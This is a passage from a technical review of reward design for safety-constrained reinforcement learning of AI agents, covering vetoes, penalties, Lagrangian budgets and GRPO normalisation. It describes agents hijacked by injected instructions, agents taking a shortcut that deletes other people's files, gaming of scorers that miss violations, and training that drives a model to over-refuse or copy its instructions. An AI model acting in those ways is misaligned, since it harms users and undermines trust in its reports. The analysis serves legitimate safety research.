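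Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, used an additive penalty. Their agents work in simulated systems, such as a hotel-booking service or a document store, where an attacker has planted an instruction in data that the agent will read. Programs check the final state of the system to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. The reward is the score for the user's task minus the score for the injected one:

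$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{task}}(\tau) - R_{\text{injected}}(\tau)$$

This reward is $R - \lambda C$ with $\lambda = 1$. If each score is either 0 or 1, an agent that completes both the user's task and the attacker's gets zero, the same as one that does nothing. A veto would also give both agents zero. An agent that completes only the attacker's task gets $-1$, where a veto would give zero. The training data, ToolHazard-Align, uses 60 environments, none of which appear in the test benchmark. Mou and colleagues fine-tuned two models on successful trajectories and then applied GRPO with this reward.

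| Model and training | User tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 38.2% | 25.1% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned only | 67.3% | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, ToolHazard-Align | 70.7% | 22.8% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 67.6% | 36.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned only | 74.2% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, ToolHazard-Align | 75.9% | 18.1% | 18.3% |

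The first two result columns come from the paper's own benchmark, while AgentDojo is independent. The full training improved both completion and security compared with fine-tuning alone. Mou and colleagues point out that an agent can't earn the highest reward by refusing everything, because that reward requires completing the user's task. But about a fifth of the attacks in the paper's own benchmark still succeeded. One possible reason is that the reward is the same for completing both the user's task and the attacker's as for completing neither, so an agent that often gets hijacked while doing useful work wouldn't earn more by stopping.

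### Vetoes and constraints in simulated driving

The agents, data and tests differ too much between these studies to rank the rules. Girgis and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training one vision-language model in several ways on NAVSIM-v2, a driving benchmark. The model, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, plans the next four seconds of driving. It started from a checkpoint trained to imitate human drivers.

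The benchmark's score itself works as a veto. It is the product of four checks, each 0 or 1, and a weighted average of route progress, comfort and similar measures. To pass the checks, a plan must avoid causing a collision, stay in the drivable area, drive in the right direction and obey traffic lights. A plan that fails any check scores zero, unless the human driver broke the same rule. Stage 1 of the test uses 450 real scenes, and stage 2 uses 5,462 synthetic ones in which the car often starts in a bad position and has to recover.

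Girgis and colleagues used this score as the training reward in the veto runs. In the constrained runs, the reward was the weighted average alone, and separate constraints limited the failure rates on collisions, drivable area and direction to 1% each. The model almost never ran traffic lights. They also trained models with fixed weights, either equal or chosen to emphasise the drivable area, where the starting model was weakest. The last three columns in the table are for stage 1.

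| Training | Stage 1 score | Stage 2 score | No at-fault collision | Stayed in drivable area | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.651 | 0.444 | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| GRPO, veto | 0.612 | 0.381 | 89.7% | 80.0% | 0.944 |
| GRPO, equal fixed weights | 0.490 | 0.370 | 90.8% | 66.1% | 0.954 |
| GRPO, chosen fixed weights | 0.623 | 0.385 | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 |
| GRPO, constraints | 0.774 | 0.516 | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 |
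| PPO, veto | 0.589 | 0.415 | 94.4% | 73.1% | 0.862 |
| PPO, constraints | 0.737 | 0.536 | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 |

Constraints did better than vetoes with both algorithms and in both stages. The veto runs ended below the imitation checkpoint, although they trained on the benchmark's evaluation score. Girgis and colleagues explain that the veto's product removes the learning signal whenever any check fails. A plan that breaks one rule gets the same zero as one that breaks three, so training can't work on one rule at a time. Separate constraints still provide a useful gradient when the model complies only partly.

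There is probably another cause as well, because a missing signal should leave the model near its starting point rather than make it worse. The progress column suggests that pressure to make progress contributed. When every plan in a group passes the checks, under a veto the plans differ in score only on progress and the other driving-quality measures, and the veto runs did learn to drive further. With GRPO, collisions also rose from 4.7% to 10.3% of stage 1 scenes. In the constrained runs, the weights on reward and constraints add up to 1, so failing a constraint also reduces the pressure to make progress.

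Adding penalties wasn't enough on its own in the fixed-weight runs. The chosen weights did about as well as the veto, and equal weights did worse. But Girgis and colleagues tried only these two sets of weights, so a better set may exist. The fixed-weight and constrained GRPO runs in the table also normalise each signal separately. When reward and costs were combined before normalisation, the constrained run scored 0.743 and 0.436, compared with 0.651 and 0.444 for the imitation checkpoint, and still beat the veto in stage 2.

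The constrained GRPO model's better scores came with less progress along the route, and it still left the drivable area in 7.2% of stage 1 scenes, although its limit in training was 1%. The driving results have no error bars, and four-second plans are much shorter than an agent's trajectory. The experiment is good evidence that a veto can harm training, but not that it usually will for tool-using agents.

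### The case for vetoes

A veto needs no budget, dual update or multiplier. The designer doesn't have to decide how many successes make up for a deleted dataset, because a trajectory that deletes one gets zero reward whatever else it achieves. A scorer that overstates the average violation rate can't push a multiplier to its cap, but each false alarm still cancels the reward of a good run.

Gates have also done better than weighted sums in at least one controlled comparison. In *AUDITPLAN*, Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model to write a short hidden plan before each answer, naming the threat and the action it would take. One reward added up scores for the plan and the answer. The other used the same components plus a gate, which gave a large bonus for a safe answer only if the plan was also correct. With the gate, successful attacks fell from 24.0% to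 11.6% and refusals of harmless prompts from 11.0% to 2.0%.

This result concerns single-turn chat, and the weighted-sum figures appear to come from one training run, while the gate's come from three. The gate is gentler than the driving veto. It gives $+2$ for a safe answer with a correct plan, $-0.5$ for a safe answer with a wrong plan and $-2$ for an unsafe answer with a correct plan. The ordinary component scores still count, so different kinds of failure receive different rewards during training. But gates with several levels can create odd incentives. This one gives zero for an unsafe answer with a wrong plan, which is more than it gives for a safe answer with a wrong plan, so Jampani and colleagues rely on the other components to offset the difference.

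A veto avoids an exchange rate only within a single trajectory. Since $R(1-C) = R - RC$, the veto subtracts exactly the task reward that each violation cancels, and training maximises the average. The agent discussed earlier has a risky strategy that succeeds 90% of the time with a 10% violation rate, and a careful strategy that succeeds 70% of the time with no violations. Even if every violation happens in a successful run, the risky strategy averages 0.80 under the veto and the careful one 0.70. Training with the veto therefore favours the risky strategy, even though its violation rate is five times the 2% budget.

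## How large a safety penalty must be

Under a veto, an agent that commits a violation loses at most the reward for one success, which is too little to deter the risky strategy. A trainer can set a fixed penalty larger than that, and a short calculation shows how large it must be.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a shortcut raises the expected task reward by $\Delta R$ and the probability of a violation by $\Delta q$, compared with the careful way of doing the task. The scorer catches a share $s$ of violations. Under the score $R - \lambda C$, taking the shortcut changes the expected score by $\Delta R - \lambda s\,\Delta q$, so training favours the careful way only if

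$$\lambda > \frac{\Delta R}{s\,\Delta q}$$

The risky strategy adds 0.2 to the success rate and 0.1 to the violation rate. With a perfect scorer, the break-even penalty is 2, which matches the Lagrangian result. If the scorer catches only half of the violations, the break-even penalty rises to 4. False alarms raise it further because they penalize careful runs too. If the scorer flags a share $f$ of safe runs, $s - f$ replaces $s$ in the formula. On MCPHunt, GLM-5.2 flags 31% of violations and 2.1% of safe runs, so the break-even penalty at those rates would be about 6.9.

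Shortcuts that rarely cause harm need the largest penalties. If a shortcut turns certain failure into certain success but always causes a violation, any penalty above 1 deters it. If another raises the chance of success by five percentage points and the chance of a violation by only 0.1 points, the penalty must exceed 50. But with a penalty of 50, an agent also does better to decline any task that carries more than a 2% chance of a violation, even when it is sure to succeed.

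### The usable range in the clean-up task

The eight clean-up attempts show both limits. Their mean task reward is 0.5 and their mean cost is 0.25, so the mean score is $0.5 - 0.25\lambda$. Subtracting it from each score gives:

| Outcome | Score minus group mean | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | $0.5 + 0.25\lambda$ | Always reinforces |
| Unsafe success | $0.5 - 0.75\lambda$ | Reinforces below $\lambda = 0.67$ |
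| Harmless failure | $-0.5 + 0.25\lambda$ | Reinforces above $\lambda = 2$ |

Between 0.67 and 2, the update reinforces only the safe successes. Below that range it teaches the agent to delete other people's files, and above it the agent learns to decline. (Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the size of these numbers but not their signs.)

For any group with success rate $m$ and violation rate $c$, the same calculation gives

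$$\frac{1-m}{1-c} < \lambda < \frac{m}{c}$$

The limits therefore move as the agent learns, and the success rate alone doesn't determine where they go.

| Group of eight | Safe successes | Unsafe successes | Harmless failures | Usable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.86 to 2 |
| The attempts above | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 to 2 |
| Later, if the shortcut spreads | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
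| Later, if the careful method spreads | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.29 to 6 |

A trainer who chose $\lambda = 1.8$ early would see it work in the first two groups. If the agent then learned the shortcut faster than the careful method, success would rise to 75% and the same penalty would start to reinforce harmless failures. Success rates also differ between prompts at any point in training, so a constant that suits easy tasks may be wrong for hard ones.

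A penalty of 1 is too small for the two-strategy agent, whose break-even penalty is 2, even though 1 lies inside the range whenever successes outnumber violations. Nine in ten of that agent's risky runs end without a violation, and when one of them succeeds, the update reinforces the risky strategy. The break-even penalty also changes during training. If the risky strategy's success rate rises from 90% to 97% while the careful strategy's stays at 70%, the break-even penalty rises from 2 to 2.7, and a constant penalty of 2.1 no longer deters the risky strategy.

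Missed violations raise the range of usable penalties. Suppose the scorer overlooks the deleted backups in trajectory 4. Both limits then double: the update stops reinforcing the two unsafe successes, taken together, only above $\lambda = 1.33$, and it starts reinforcing harmless failures above $\lambda = 4$. But trajectory 4 is now scored as a safe success, and its score is $0.5 + 0.125\lambda$ above the mean, so raising the penalty reinforces it more strongly. If the agent can learn which deletions the scorer misses, a larger $\lambda$ pushes the agent towards those deletions.

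### A penalty that acts only above the budget

An ordinary fixed penalty charges for every violation, including those the budget allows. That is why no constant could produce the 20% mix of strategies without a KL penalty. A hinge penalty charges only for the excess:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda \max\big(J_C(\pi) - d,\; 0\big)$$

In the two-strategy example, using the risky strategy more often raises the objective until violations reach 2%. Beyond that point, the slope is $0.2 - 0.1\lambda$, which is negative for any $\lambda$ above 2. Weights of 3 and 300 therefore have the same optimum, with 74% success and 2% violations. In optimisation theory, such a penalty is called exact because a finite weight gives the solution of the constrained problem. A penalty on the squared excess isn't exact, and with a weight of 100 it would leave this agent one percentage point over budget.

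When strong duality holds, the penalty weight $\lambda$ only has to exceed the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$. Every policy satisfies $J_R \le V(d) + \lambda^*(J_C - d)$, where $V(d)$ is the best reward within the budget. With the hinge penalty subtracted, a policy over budget therefore scores at most $V(d) - (\lambda - \lambda^*)(J_C - d)$, which is less than $V(d)$ if $\lambda > \lambda^*$. The value of $\lambda^*$ is still unknown during training, but overestimating it no longer changes which policies are optimal, at least in theory.

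Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, apply this penalty to single-turn chat and call the method CS-RLHF. They object that Lagrangian training guarantees safety only on average over a series of policies, and that nobody can usefully average the weights of large models. Under their certificate, if rewards lie within $\pm R_{\max}$ and $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, the best policy for the hinge objective exceeds the budget by at most $\varepsilon$ and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within budget. The proof is that a policy exceeding the budget by more than $\varepsilon$ would score below $R_{\max} - \lambda\varepsilon \le 0$, while the best policy within budget incurs no penalty and scores at least zero.

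The last step of the proof assumes that this policy's reward isn't negative, but a reward bounded by $\pm R_{\max}$ can be. Doubling the required $\lambda$ fixes this. The certificate also applies to the true optimum of the objective, which gradient training may not reach, and it limits the cost model's average score rather than actual harm. As Pandit and colleagues acknowledge, it holds in expectation, not for each response.

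The required weight is 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the allowed excess is 0.01, although the threshold in the two-strategy example is only 2. Pandit and colleagues used a weight of 20 and did not estimate $R_{\max}$. Their settings list a clipping range of 50 for scores. If rewards could reach 50, a weight of 20 would guarantee only that the average cost is at most 2.5 over budget, which is uninformative because their cost never exceeds 1.

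Training must also estimate $J_C$ from a batch. In CS-RLHF, the cost term has its full weight when the batch's average cost exceeds the threshold and no weight otherwise. Suppose an agent's true violation rate equals its budget of 2%, and each batch has 32 trajectories. One violation puts a batch over budget, so the penalty applies in 48% of batches. At a true rate of 1%, it still applies in 28%. Batch noise therefore tends to push the violation rate below the budget, and a large $\lambda$ strengthens this effect.

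### The evidence for CS-RLHF

CS-RLHF also replaces Safe RLHF's cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 responses that people labelled safe or unsafe. To separate the effects of the two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained a policy with each combination and had people judge the policies' answers to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark for attempts to get around a model's safety training.

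| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Learned multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Hinge penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Learned multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Hinge penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The hinge did better with both cost models, and WildGuard, an independent safety classifier, ranked the four policies in the same order. In comparisons on 1,172 prompts, people preferred the full method to Safe RLHF 59% of the time on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, counting each tie as half a win.

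However, the baseline may have been unusually weak. Pandit and colleagues tested Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data, and it classified 422 of the 466 safe responses as unsafe. Its overall accuracy was 58%, whereas Dai and colleagues reported between 84% and 96%. A mismatch in how the two teams used the model could explain the difference, and would also have weakened the Safe RLHF policies.

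Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparison term in Safe RLHF's loss can give a safe response a positive cost if it is slightly less safe than another safe response, because the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of labels. In their example, the safer response has a cost of $-0.9$ and the other settles at about $+0.1$. But they count one safety label per response, while Safe RLHF's published loss includes both responses' labels in every comparison. With that loss, the second response's cost settles at $-0.45$, which correctly classifies it as safe.

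Pandit and colleagues' tests of $\lambda$ also fit the theory poorly. With a weight of 30, every response fell in the region that their cost model counts as safe, but many became much less helpful. An exact penalty shouldn't do this, since its optimum stays the same once the weight is large enough. Batch noise is one possible cause. Another is the cost threshold, which their settings give as $-0.4$ and $-0.5$ for a cost between 0 and 1. If these values are literal, the penalty never switches off and the hinge becomes an ordinary fixed penalty. The values more likely follow Safe RLHF's sign convention, in which case the budget is an average cost of 0.4 or 0.5, which is very loose. In either case, Pandit and colleagues chose their weight by trying several values, and they say the right one depends on the task.

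### Constants against budgets on one model

Han compared budgets with constant penalties on the small vision-language model used in the calibration experiments, with Jev as the scorer. Each row in the table is a single training run.

| Training | Harmful answers, held-out prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts | Harm multiplier at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | 12.2% | 4% | none |
| Harm budget 0.20 | 12.0% | 2% | 0 |
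| Harm budget 0.10 | 7.6% | 3% | 1.42 |
| Harm budget 0.05 | 6.5% | 3% | 3.78 |
| Constant $\lambda = 2$ | 8.1% | 5% | 2 |
| Constant $\lambda = 1.42$ | 12.0% | 4% | 1.42 |

Tighter budgets led to less harm. Under the loosest budget, the multiplier rose to 0.98 and then fell back to zero once the model met the constraint, so the result hardly differed from training without a budget. Under the tightest, the multiplier was still rising after 80 steps, and the estimated harm in training was 9%, still above the 5% budget.

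A constant penalty of $\lambda = 2$ matched the 0.10 budget, since the difference between 8.1% and 7.6% is well within chance. But Han took the value 2 from the constrained run, where it was the multiplier's peak. That run settled at 1.42, which had almost no effect as a constant, so a trainer who copied the final multiplier from one budgeted run into later runs would have lost the benefit. The constant of 2 also didn't transfer to another scorer. With the open 4-billion-parameter scorer, it gave 9.7% harm, compared with 7.1% for a calibrated budget.

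Han tested two constant weights with one run each, which is too little evidence to conclude that only the multiplier's path shows which weight works. Across three seeds, harm under the 0.10 budget ranged from 5.1% to 9.8%, and the difference in harm between the two constant weights is about as large as this variation. The average multiplier in the three budget runs was 1.33, 1.60 and 2.36, and harm was 0.2, 4.6 and 5.7 points lower, respectively, than without a budget. These results are consistent with a threshold near 1.5, but three runs are too few to establish one.

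The experiment also isn't a direct test of the break-even rule. On harmful requests, Han's reward depends only on the harm score, so the responses rank in the same order for every $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ gives harmful requests more weight relative to harmless ones and to the KL penalty. In the clean-up task, by contrast, one trajectory can both earn the task reward and incur the cost, and $\lambda$ determines which matters more.

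### Reports of badly sized penalties

Some researchers describe what went wrong when they chose fixed weights badly. These are observations from their own development work, without controlled comparisons.

In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to write social media posts. Penalties for style faults, such as echoing the prompt and repeating phrases, could total $-0.85$, while typical rewards were between 0.1 and 0.8. The model began to copy familiar text, including its own instructions, which they interpret as avoiding penalties instead of seeking reward. This resembles the upper limit in the clean-up task, where a large penalty makes doing nothing better than average. Krishnan and Evans cut the penalties by 60% to 75%, but they also give $-0.85$ as the maximum after the cut, so it is unclear how large the penalties were when the copying began.

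One recommendation is to cap combined penalties at half of a typical reward. This may be sensible for style, but it would be a bad rule for safety. If success earns a reward of 1 and a violation incurs a penalty of 0.5, an agent that can succeed only by deleting someone's dataset still gains by deleting it.

Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, trained vision-language models to ask a clarifying question when a request might be dangerous. Their method, SAFE-PRO, weights safety at 1.0, a penalty for refusing harmless requests at 0.3, helpfulness at 0.2 and avoiding unnecessary questions at 0.05. When they weighted the safety reward and the refusal penalty nearly equally in early experiments, the model oscillated between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. They published no data on those runs.

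A version of the break-even rule shows how the refusal weight $w$ affects when refusing is better than answering. Suppose a model can't tell whether a request is harmful and assigns probability $p$ that it is. Ignoring the two smaller terms, answering earns $1 - p$ on average, and refusing earns $1 - w(1-p)$. Refusing is better when $p$ exceeds $w/(1+w)$, which is 50% for equal weights and 23% for $w = 0.3$. The lower weight therefore makes the model refuse in more doubtful cases, but it doesn't explain why the model oscillated.

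Cai and colleagues found that removing the refusal penalty altogether also made results worse. Refusals on a benchmark of harmless requests rose from 19.7% to 33.5%. The share of dialogues with a harmful user that ended in an unsafe answer also rose slightly, from 15.8% to 18.0%.

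## How group normalisation changes the weight on safety

GRPO divides every score in a group by the group's standard deviation, which depends on the penalty $\lambda$. The effective weight on safety can therefore differ greatly from the value that the trainer set or the dual update reached.

The trainer can normalise before or after combining $R$ and $C$. Joint normalisation computes $S = R - \lambda C$ for each trajectory and then normalises $S$ within the group. Separate normalisation normalises $R$ and $C$ individually within the group, then weights and adds them.

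### The effective weight under joint normalisation

Let $Z_R = (R - \bar R)/\sigma_R$ and $Z_C = (C - \bar C)/\sigma_C$ be the normalised reward and cost. The jointly normalised advantage is then

$$A = \frac{S - \bar S}{\sigma_S} = \frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\, Z_R \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}\, Z_C, \qquad \sigma_S^2 = \sigma_R^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_C^2 - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, C)$$

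Girgis and colleagues call $\lambda\sigma_C/\sigma_S$ the effective multiplier. In the eight clean-up attempts, $\sigma_R$ is 0.5 and $\sigma_C$ is 0.433. The covariance is positive, at 0.125, because only successful attempts included violations.

| $\lambda$ | Weight on $Z_R$ | Weight on $Z_C$ | Safe success | Unsafe success | Harmless failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
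| 0.5 | 1.21 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 1.13 | 0.91 | −1.69 | 0.39 |
| Very large | 0 | 1.00 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.58 |

Normalised advantages always have a standard deviation of 1, so reward and cost share an update of fixed size. Raising $\lambda$ tenfold, from 0.5 to 5, only doubles the effective weight on cost, while the weight on reward falls by more than three quarters. The weight on cost peaks at $\lambda = 2$, and raising $\lambda$ further mostly reduces the weight on reward.

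The ratio of the two weights is still proportional to $\lambda$, so each group's update points in the direction given by the Lagrangian, but its size is wrong. The size matters because a batch combines updates from many prompts. On a prompt where no attempt deletes anything, the weight on reward stays at 1 for every $\lambda$, while on the clean-up task it falls to 0.26. A high multiplier therefore shifts training from completing the risky tasks towards completing the safe ones.

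Joint normalisation also makes the result depend on the signals' scales. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with one reward for agreement between sampled answers and another for the model's confidence. When they added the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten. The same could happen when training an agent with a 0-or-1 task reward and a cost model whose scores have no fixed range.

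### The sensitivity theorem

With several constraints, raising one multiplier changes the strength of every other signal. For a fixed group, let $N_R$ be the average of $(R_i - \bar R)$ times the gradient of trajectory $i$'s log-probability, and let $N_k$ be the same average for cost $k$. The group's update is $g = (N_R - \sum_k \lambda_k N_k)/\sigma_S$. Girgis and colleagues differentiate it with respect to the multipliers. When the multipliers can vary freely, their result is equivalent to

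$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial \lambda_k} = -\frac{N_k}{\sigma_S} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S, C_k)}{\sigma_S^2}\, g$$

The term $-N_k/\sigma_S$ is the intended effect, a stronger push against cost $k$. The other term rescales the whole update, including the reward and all other constraints, and its sign depends on the covariance. In the clean-up group, this term is positive while the multiplier $\lambda$ is below 0.67, so raising $\lambda$ within that range also increases the reward's weight in the update, as the step from 0 to 0.5 in the table shows. Above 0.67, raising $\lambda$ reduces the reward's weight.

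Girgis and colleagues state the theorem for multipliers that sum to 1 with the weight on reward, so raising one multiplier lowers the others. Dividing by the shared denominator $\sigma_S$ adds a further change, which they describe as altering the relative weighting of the reward and the other constraints. That description is right across a batch. If the multiplier for deletions rises, a privacy constraint loses weight on prompts where some attempts delete files and keeps its weight on other prompts. Within one group the description overstates the problem, because the same $\sigma_S$ divides the reward and the other constraints, so their ratios to each other stay fixed.

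### When the multiplier cancels

Suppose all eight attempts succeed and two of them delete someone's files. The reward is then the same for every trajectory, so $\sigma_S = \lambda\sigma_C$ and

$$A = \frac{-\lambda\,(C - \bar C)}{\lambda\,\sigma_C} = -Z_C$$

The unsafe attempts get $-1.73$ and the safe ones $+0.58$ whether $\lambda$ is 0.01 or 100. The same happens if all eight attempts fail the task. In these groups, the penalty has the same effect whether the dual update has cut $\lambda$ almost to zero or raised it a hundredfold.

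In Han's experiments, the multiplier cancels on every harmful prompt if the scores are uncalibrated. The reward for these prompts is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the scorer's probability that the response is harmful, and the cost is $p$. The penalised score is $1 - (1+\lambda)p$, and dividing by its standard deviation removes the factor $1+\lambda$. The dual update can therefore keep raising the multiplier without changing the policy.

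### Normalising reward and cost separately

Separate normalisation uses the advantage

$$A = Z_R - \lambda Z_C$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the safe successes get an advantage of 1.58, the unsafe successes $-0.73$ and the harmless failures $-0.42$. If every attempt succeeds, the advantage is $-\lambda Z_C$, so the multiplier no longer cancels. Constrained GRPO, which Girgis and colleagues propose, combines this advantage with indicator costs and a dual update. It scales the weights on reward and costs to sum to 1, which limits how much a large multiplier can enlarge the update.

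In any one group, separate normalisation acts like an ordinary penalty of $\lambda\sigma_R/\sigma_C$ on each violation. This has a useful consequence when reward and cost are both 0 or 1. For a group with success rate $m$ and violation rate $c$, an ordinary penalty reinforces only safe successes if it lies between $(1-m)/(1-c)$ and $m/c$. The geometric mean of these limits is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{c(1-c)}} = \frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_C}$$

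which is exactly the penalty that separate normalisation applies at $\lambda = 1$.

| Group of eight | Usable range of an ordinary penalty | Penalty applied at $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.86 to 2 | 1.31 |
| The eight attempts | 0.67 to 2 | 1.15 |
| After the shortcut spreads | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.87 |
| After the careful method spreads | 0.29 to 6 | 1.31 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the update reinforces only safe successes whenever successes outnumber violations and the group contains both kinds of signal. This does not guarantee that the agent meets its budget, so the multiplier still has to adapt. For example, when the two-strategy agent always takes the risky strategy, $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_C$ are both 0.3, so $\lambda = 1$ amounts to a penalty of 1, which is below the break-even penalty of 2.

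*MO-GRPO* (2025) arrives at separate normalisation from a different problem, in which GRPO optimises one of several rewards at the expense of the rest. It reweights each reward by its variance so that all contribute equally:

$$A = \sum_k \frac{R_k - \bar R_k}{\sigma_k}$$

If a trainer enters the cost as $-\lambda C$ and normalises it separately from the reward, dividing by the standard deviation of $-\lambda C$ cancels $\lambda$ in every group. The trainer therefore has to apply the multiplier after normalisation.

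Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, apply weights after normalising each reward and then normalise the result again over the whole batch:

$$A^{\text{sum}} = \sum_k w_k Z_k, \qquad \hat A = \frac{A^{\text{sum}} - \text{batch mean}}{\text{batch standard deviation}}$$

The second step keeps the size of the update stable as the number of rewards grows, and training sometimes failed to converge without it. It scales every prompt's advantage by the same factor, because the batch has a single standard deviation.

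Their main argument for separate normalisation is that adding the rewards before normalising loses information. With two 0-or-1 rewards and two rollouts, the totals (0, 1) and (0, 2) give the same normalised advantages, although the better rollout earned one reward in the first group and both in the second. In *BalCapRL*, a paper on image captions, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove a version for continuous rewards, showing that once the other rollouts in its group are fixed, a rollout's jointly normalised advantage depends only on its total reward.

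Giving an unsafe success and a harmless failure the same advantage is less clearly a defect when the weights express a real trade-off. At $\lambda = 1$, both score 0, and a designer who chose that penalty should want their advantages to be equal. Separate normalisation gives them $-0.73$ and $-0.42$ respectively, because it applies a slightly higher penalty than the one stated. The argument for separate normalisation is stronger when nobody chose the weights carefully, which is common.

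Liu and colleagues tested tool calling with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using rewards for the format and correctness of its calls but no safety cost. Across five runs, GDPO typically achieved higher rewards on both than GRPO. They also found that when one objective is much easier than another, the model may pursue the easy one unless the harder one has a far larger weight. They address this by giving the easy reward only after the hard one reaches a threshold. For many agents, avoiding violations is easier than finishing the task, so a similar imbalance could favour inaction.

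### What separate normalisation costs

Suppose one trajectory in a group of $G$ has cost $s$ and the others have none. The mean cost is $s/G$ and the standard deviation is $s\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the violator's normalised cost is

$$Z_C = \frac{s - s/G}{s\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}$$

Group normalisation cancels the severity $s$. In a group of eight, a lone violator gets a normalised value of 2.65 whether it deleted a log file or an irreplaceable dataset. When half the group violates, each violator gets 1. A lone violator in a group of 64 gets 7.94. Verma describes the same inflation for ordinary rewards when a group splits seven to one.

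A lone false alarm in a group of $G$ trajectories also gets a normalised score of $\sqrt{G-1}$. With a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, like GLM-5.2's on MCPHunt, about 16% of groups of eight from a safe agent would contain at least one false alarm, and training would strongly discourage whatever the flagged trajectory did. Scorers that output probabilities create a related problem. If all eight trajectories are safe and their scores range from 0.010 to 0.012, normalisation rescales these meaningless differences to a standard deviation of 1.

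A floor under the standard deviation limits this. In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) train a controller for a hybrid vehicle that must finish a trip with its battery near a target level. They divide by $\max(\sigma, \varphi)$, where the floor $\varphi$ grows with the average size of the returns. They also add some of their constraint terms after normalisation, which preserves the weight on a violation and, up to a cap, its severity. Their controller met the battery target at a sustained rate of 75.4%, compared with 27.4% for PPO with a Lagrangian penalty, but the two methods differ in several other ways.

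Groups without violations provide no cost signal, since every cost equals the mean. At a violation rate of 2%, 85% of groups of eight have no violations. Groups in which every trajectory commits an equally costly violation also provide no cost signal, although they still raise the multiplier. Joint normalisation and unscaled advantages have the same limitation.

Separate normalisation also changes the objective. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for large groups, normalising a 0-or-1 reward with success probability $p$ makes training increase $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of $p$. An improvement at success rate $p$ then has the weight

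$$\frac{d}{dp}\, 2\arcsin\sqrt p = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The same formula applies to a normalised 0-or-1 cost. Reducing violations by one percentage point has a weight of 2 on a prompt where half the attempts violate, and about 10 on a prompt where 1% do. As the rate approaches zero, the weight grows without limit. The effect is much smaller in small groups, because the average weight can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$. With groups of eight, it is about 1.9 at a violation rate of 50% and 2.6 at 1%.

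An average budget weights violations equally wherever they happen, whereas this update penalises them most heavily where they are already rare. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. The budget keeps its meaning because the dual update still uses the measured violation rate. But training may produce a different policy within that budget, and the multiplier no longer measures how many successes a violation is worth.

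### Unscaled advantages and CorrGRPO

The simplest way to follow the Lagrangian is to subtract the group mean and not divide by anything:

$$A = S - \bar S$$

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, which removes GRPO's extra weight on very easy and very hard questions by not dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO also does not divide each response's loss by its length. That division matters for safety because it gives a longer unsafe trajectory a smaller penalty per token. In training on mathematics problems, Dr. GRPO greatly shortened incorrect responses.

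With unscaled advantages, a larger multiplier strengthens the update on prompts with violations, relative to both other prompts and the KL penalty. But the units of reward and cost matter again, and the size of the update can vary greatly during training.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the centred sum but divide it by a quantity that doesn't depend on scale:

$$A = \frac{\sum_l (R_l - \bar R_l)}{\sqrt{\sum_l \sum_m \hat\rho_{lm}} + \epsilon}$$

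Here $\hat\rho_{lm}$ is the correlation between components $l$ and $m$ within the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. GRPO's denominator is the same expression with covariances instead of correlations, so components with large scales dominate it. Hu and colleagues prove that switching to correlations changes only the size of each group's reward-driven gradient, not its direction.

Hu and colleagues did not design their method for multipliers, but it suits them in one respect, because its denominator does not depend on $\lambda$. With components $R$ and $-\lambda C$, the denominator is $\sqrt{2 - 2\rho} + \epsilon$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and cost. If all attempts succeed, the method sets the reward's correlations to zero, so the denominator becomes 1 and the advantage is $-\lambda(C - \bar C)$.

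| Advantage | Safe success, $\lambda = 5$ | Unsafe success | Harmless failure | Effect of $\lambda$ if all attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
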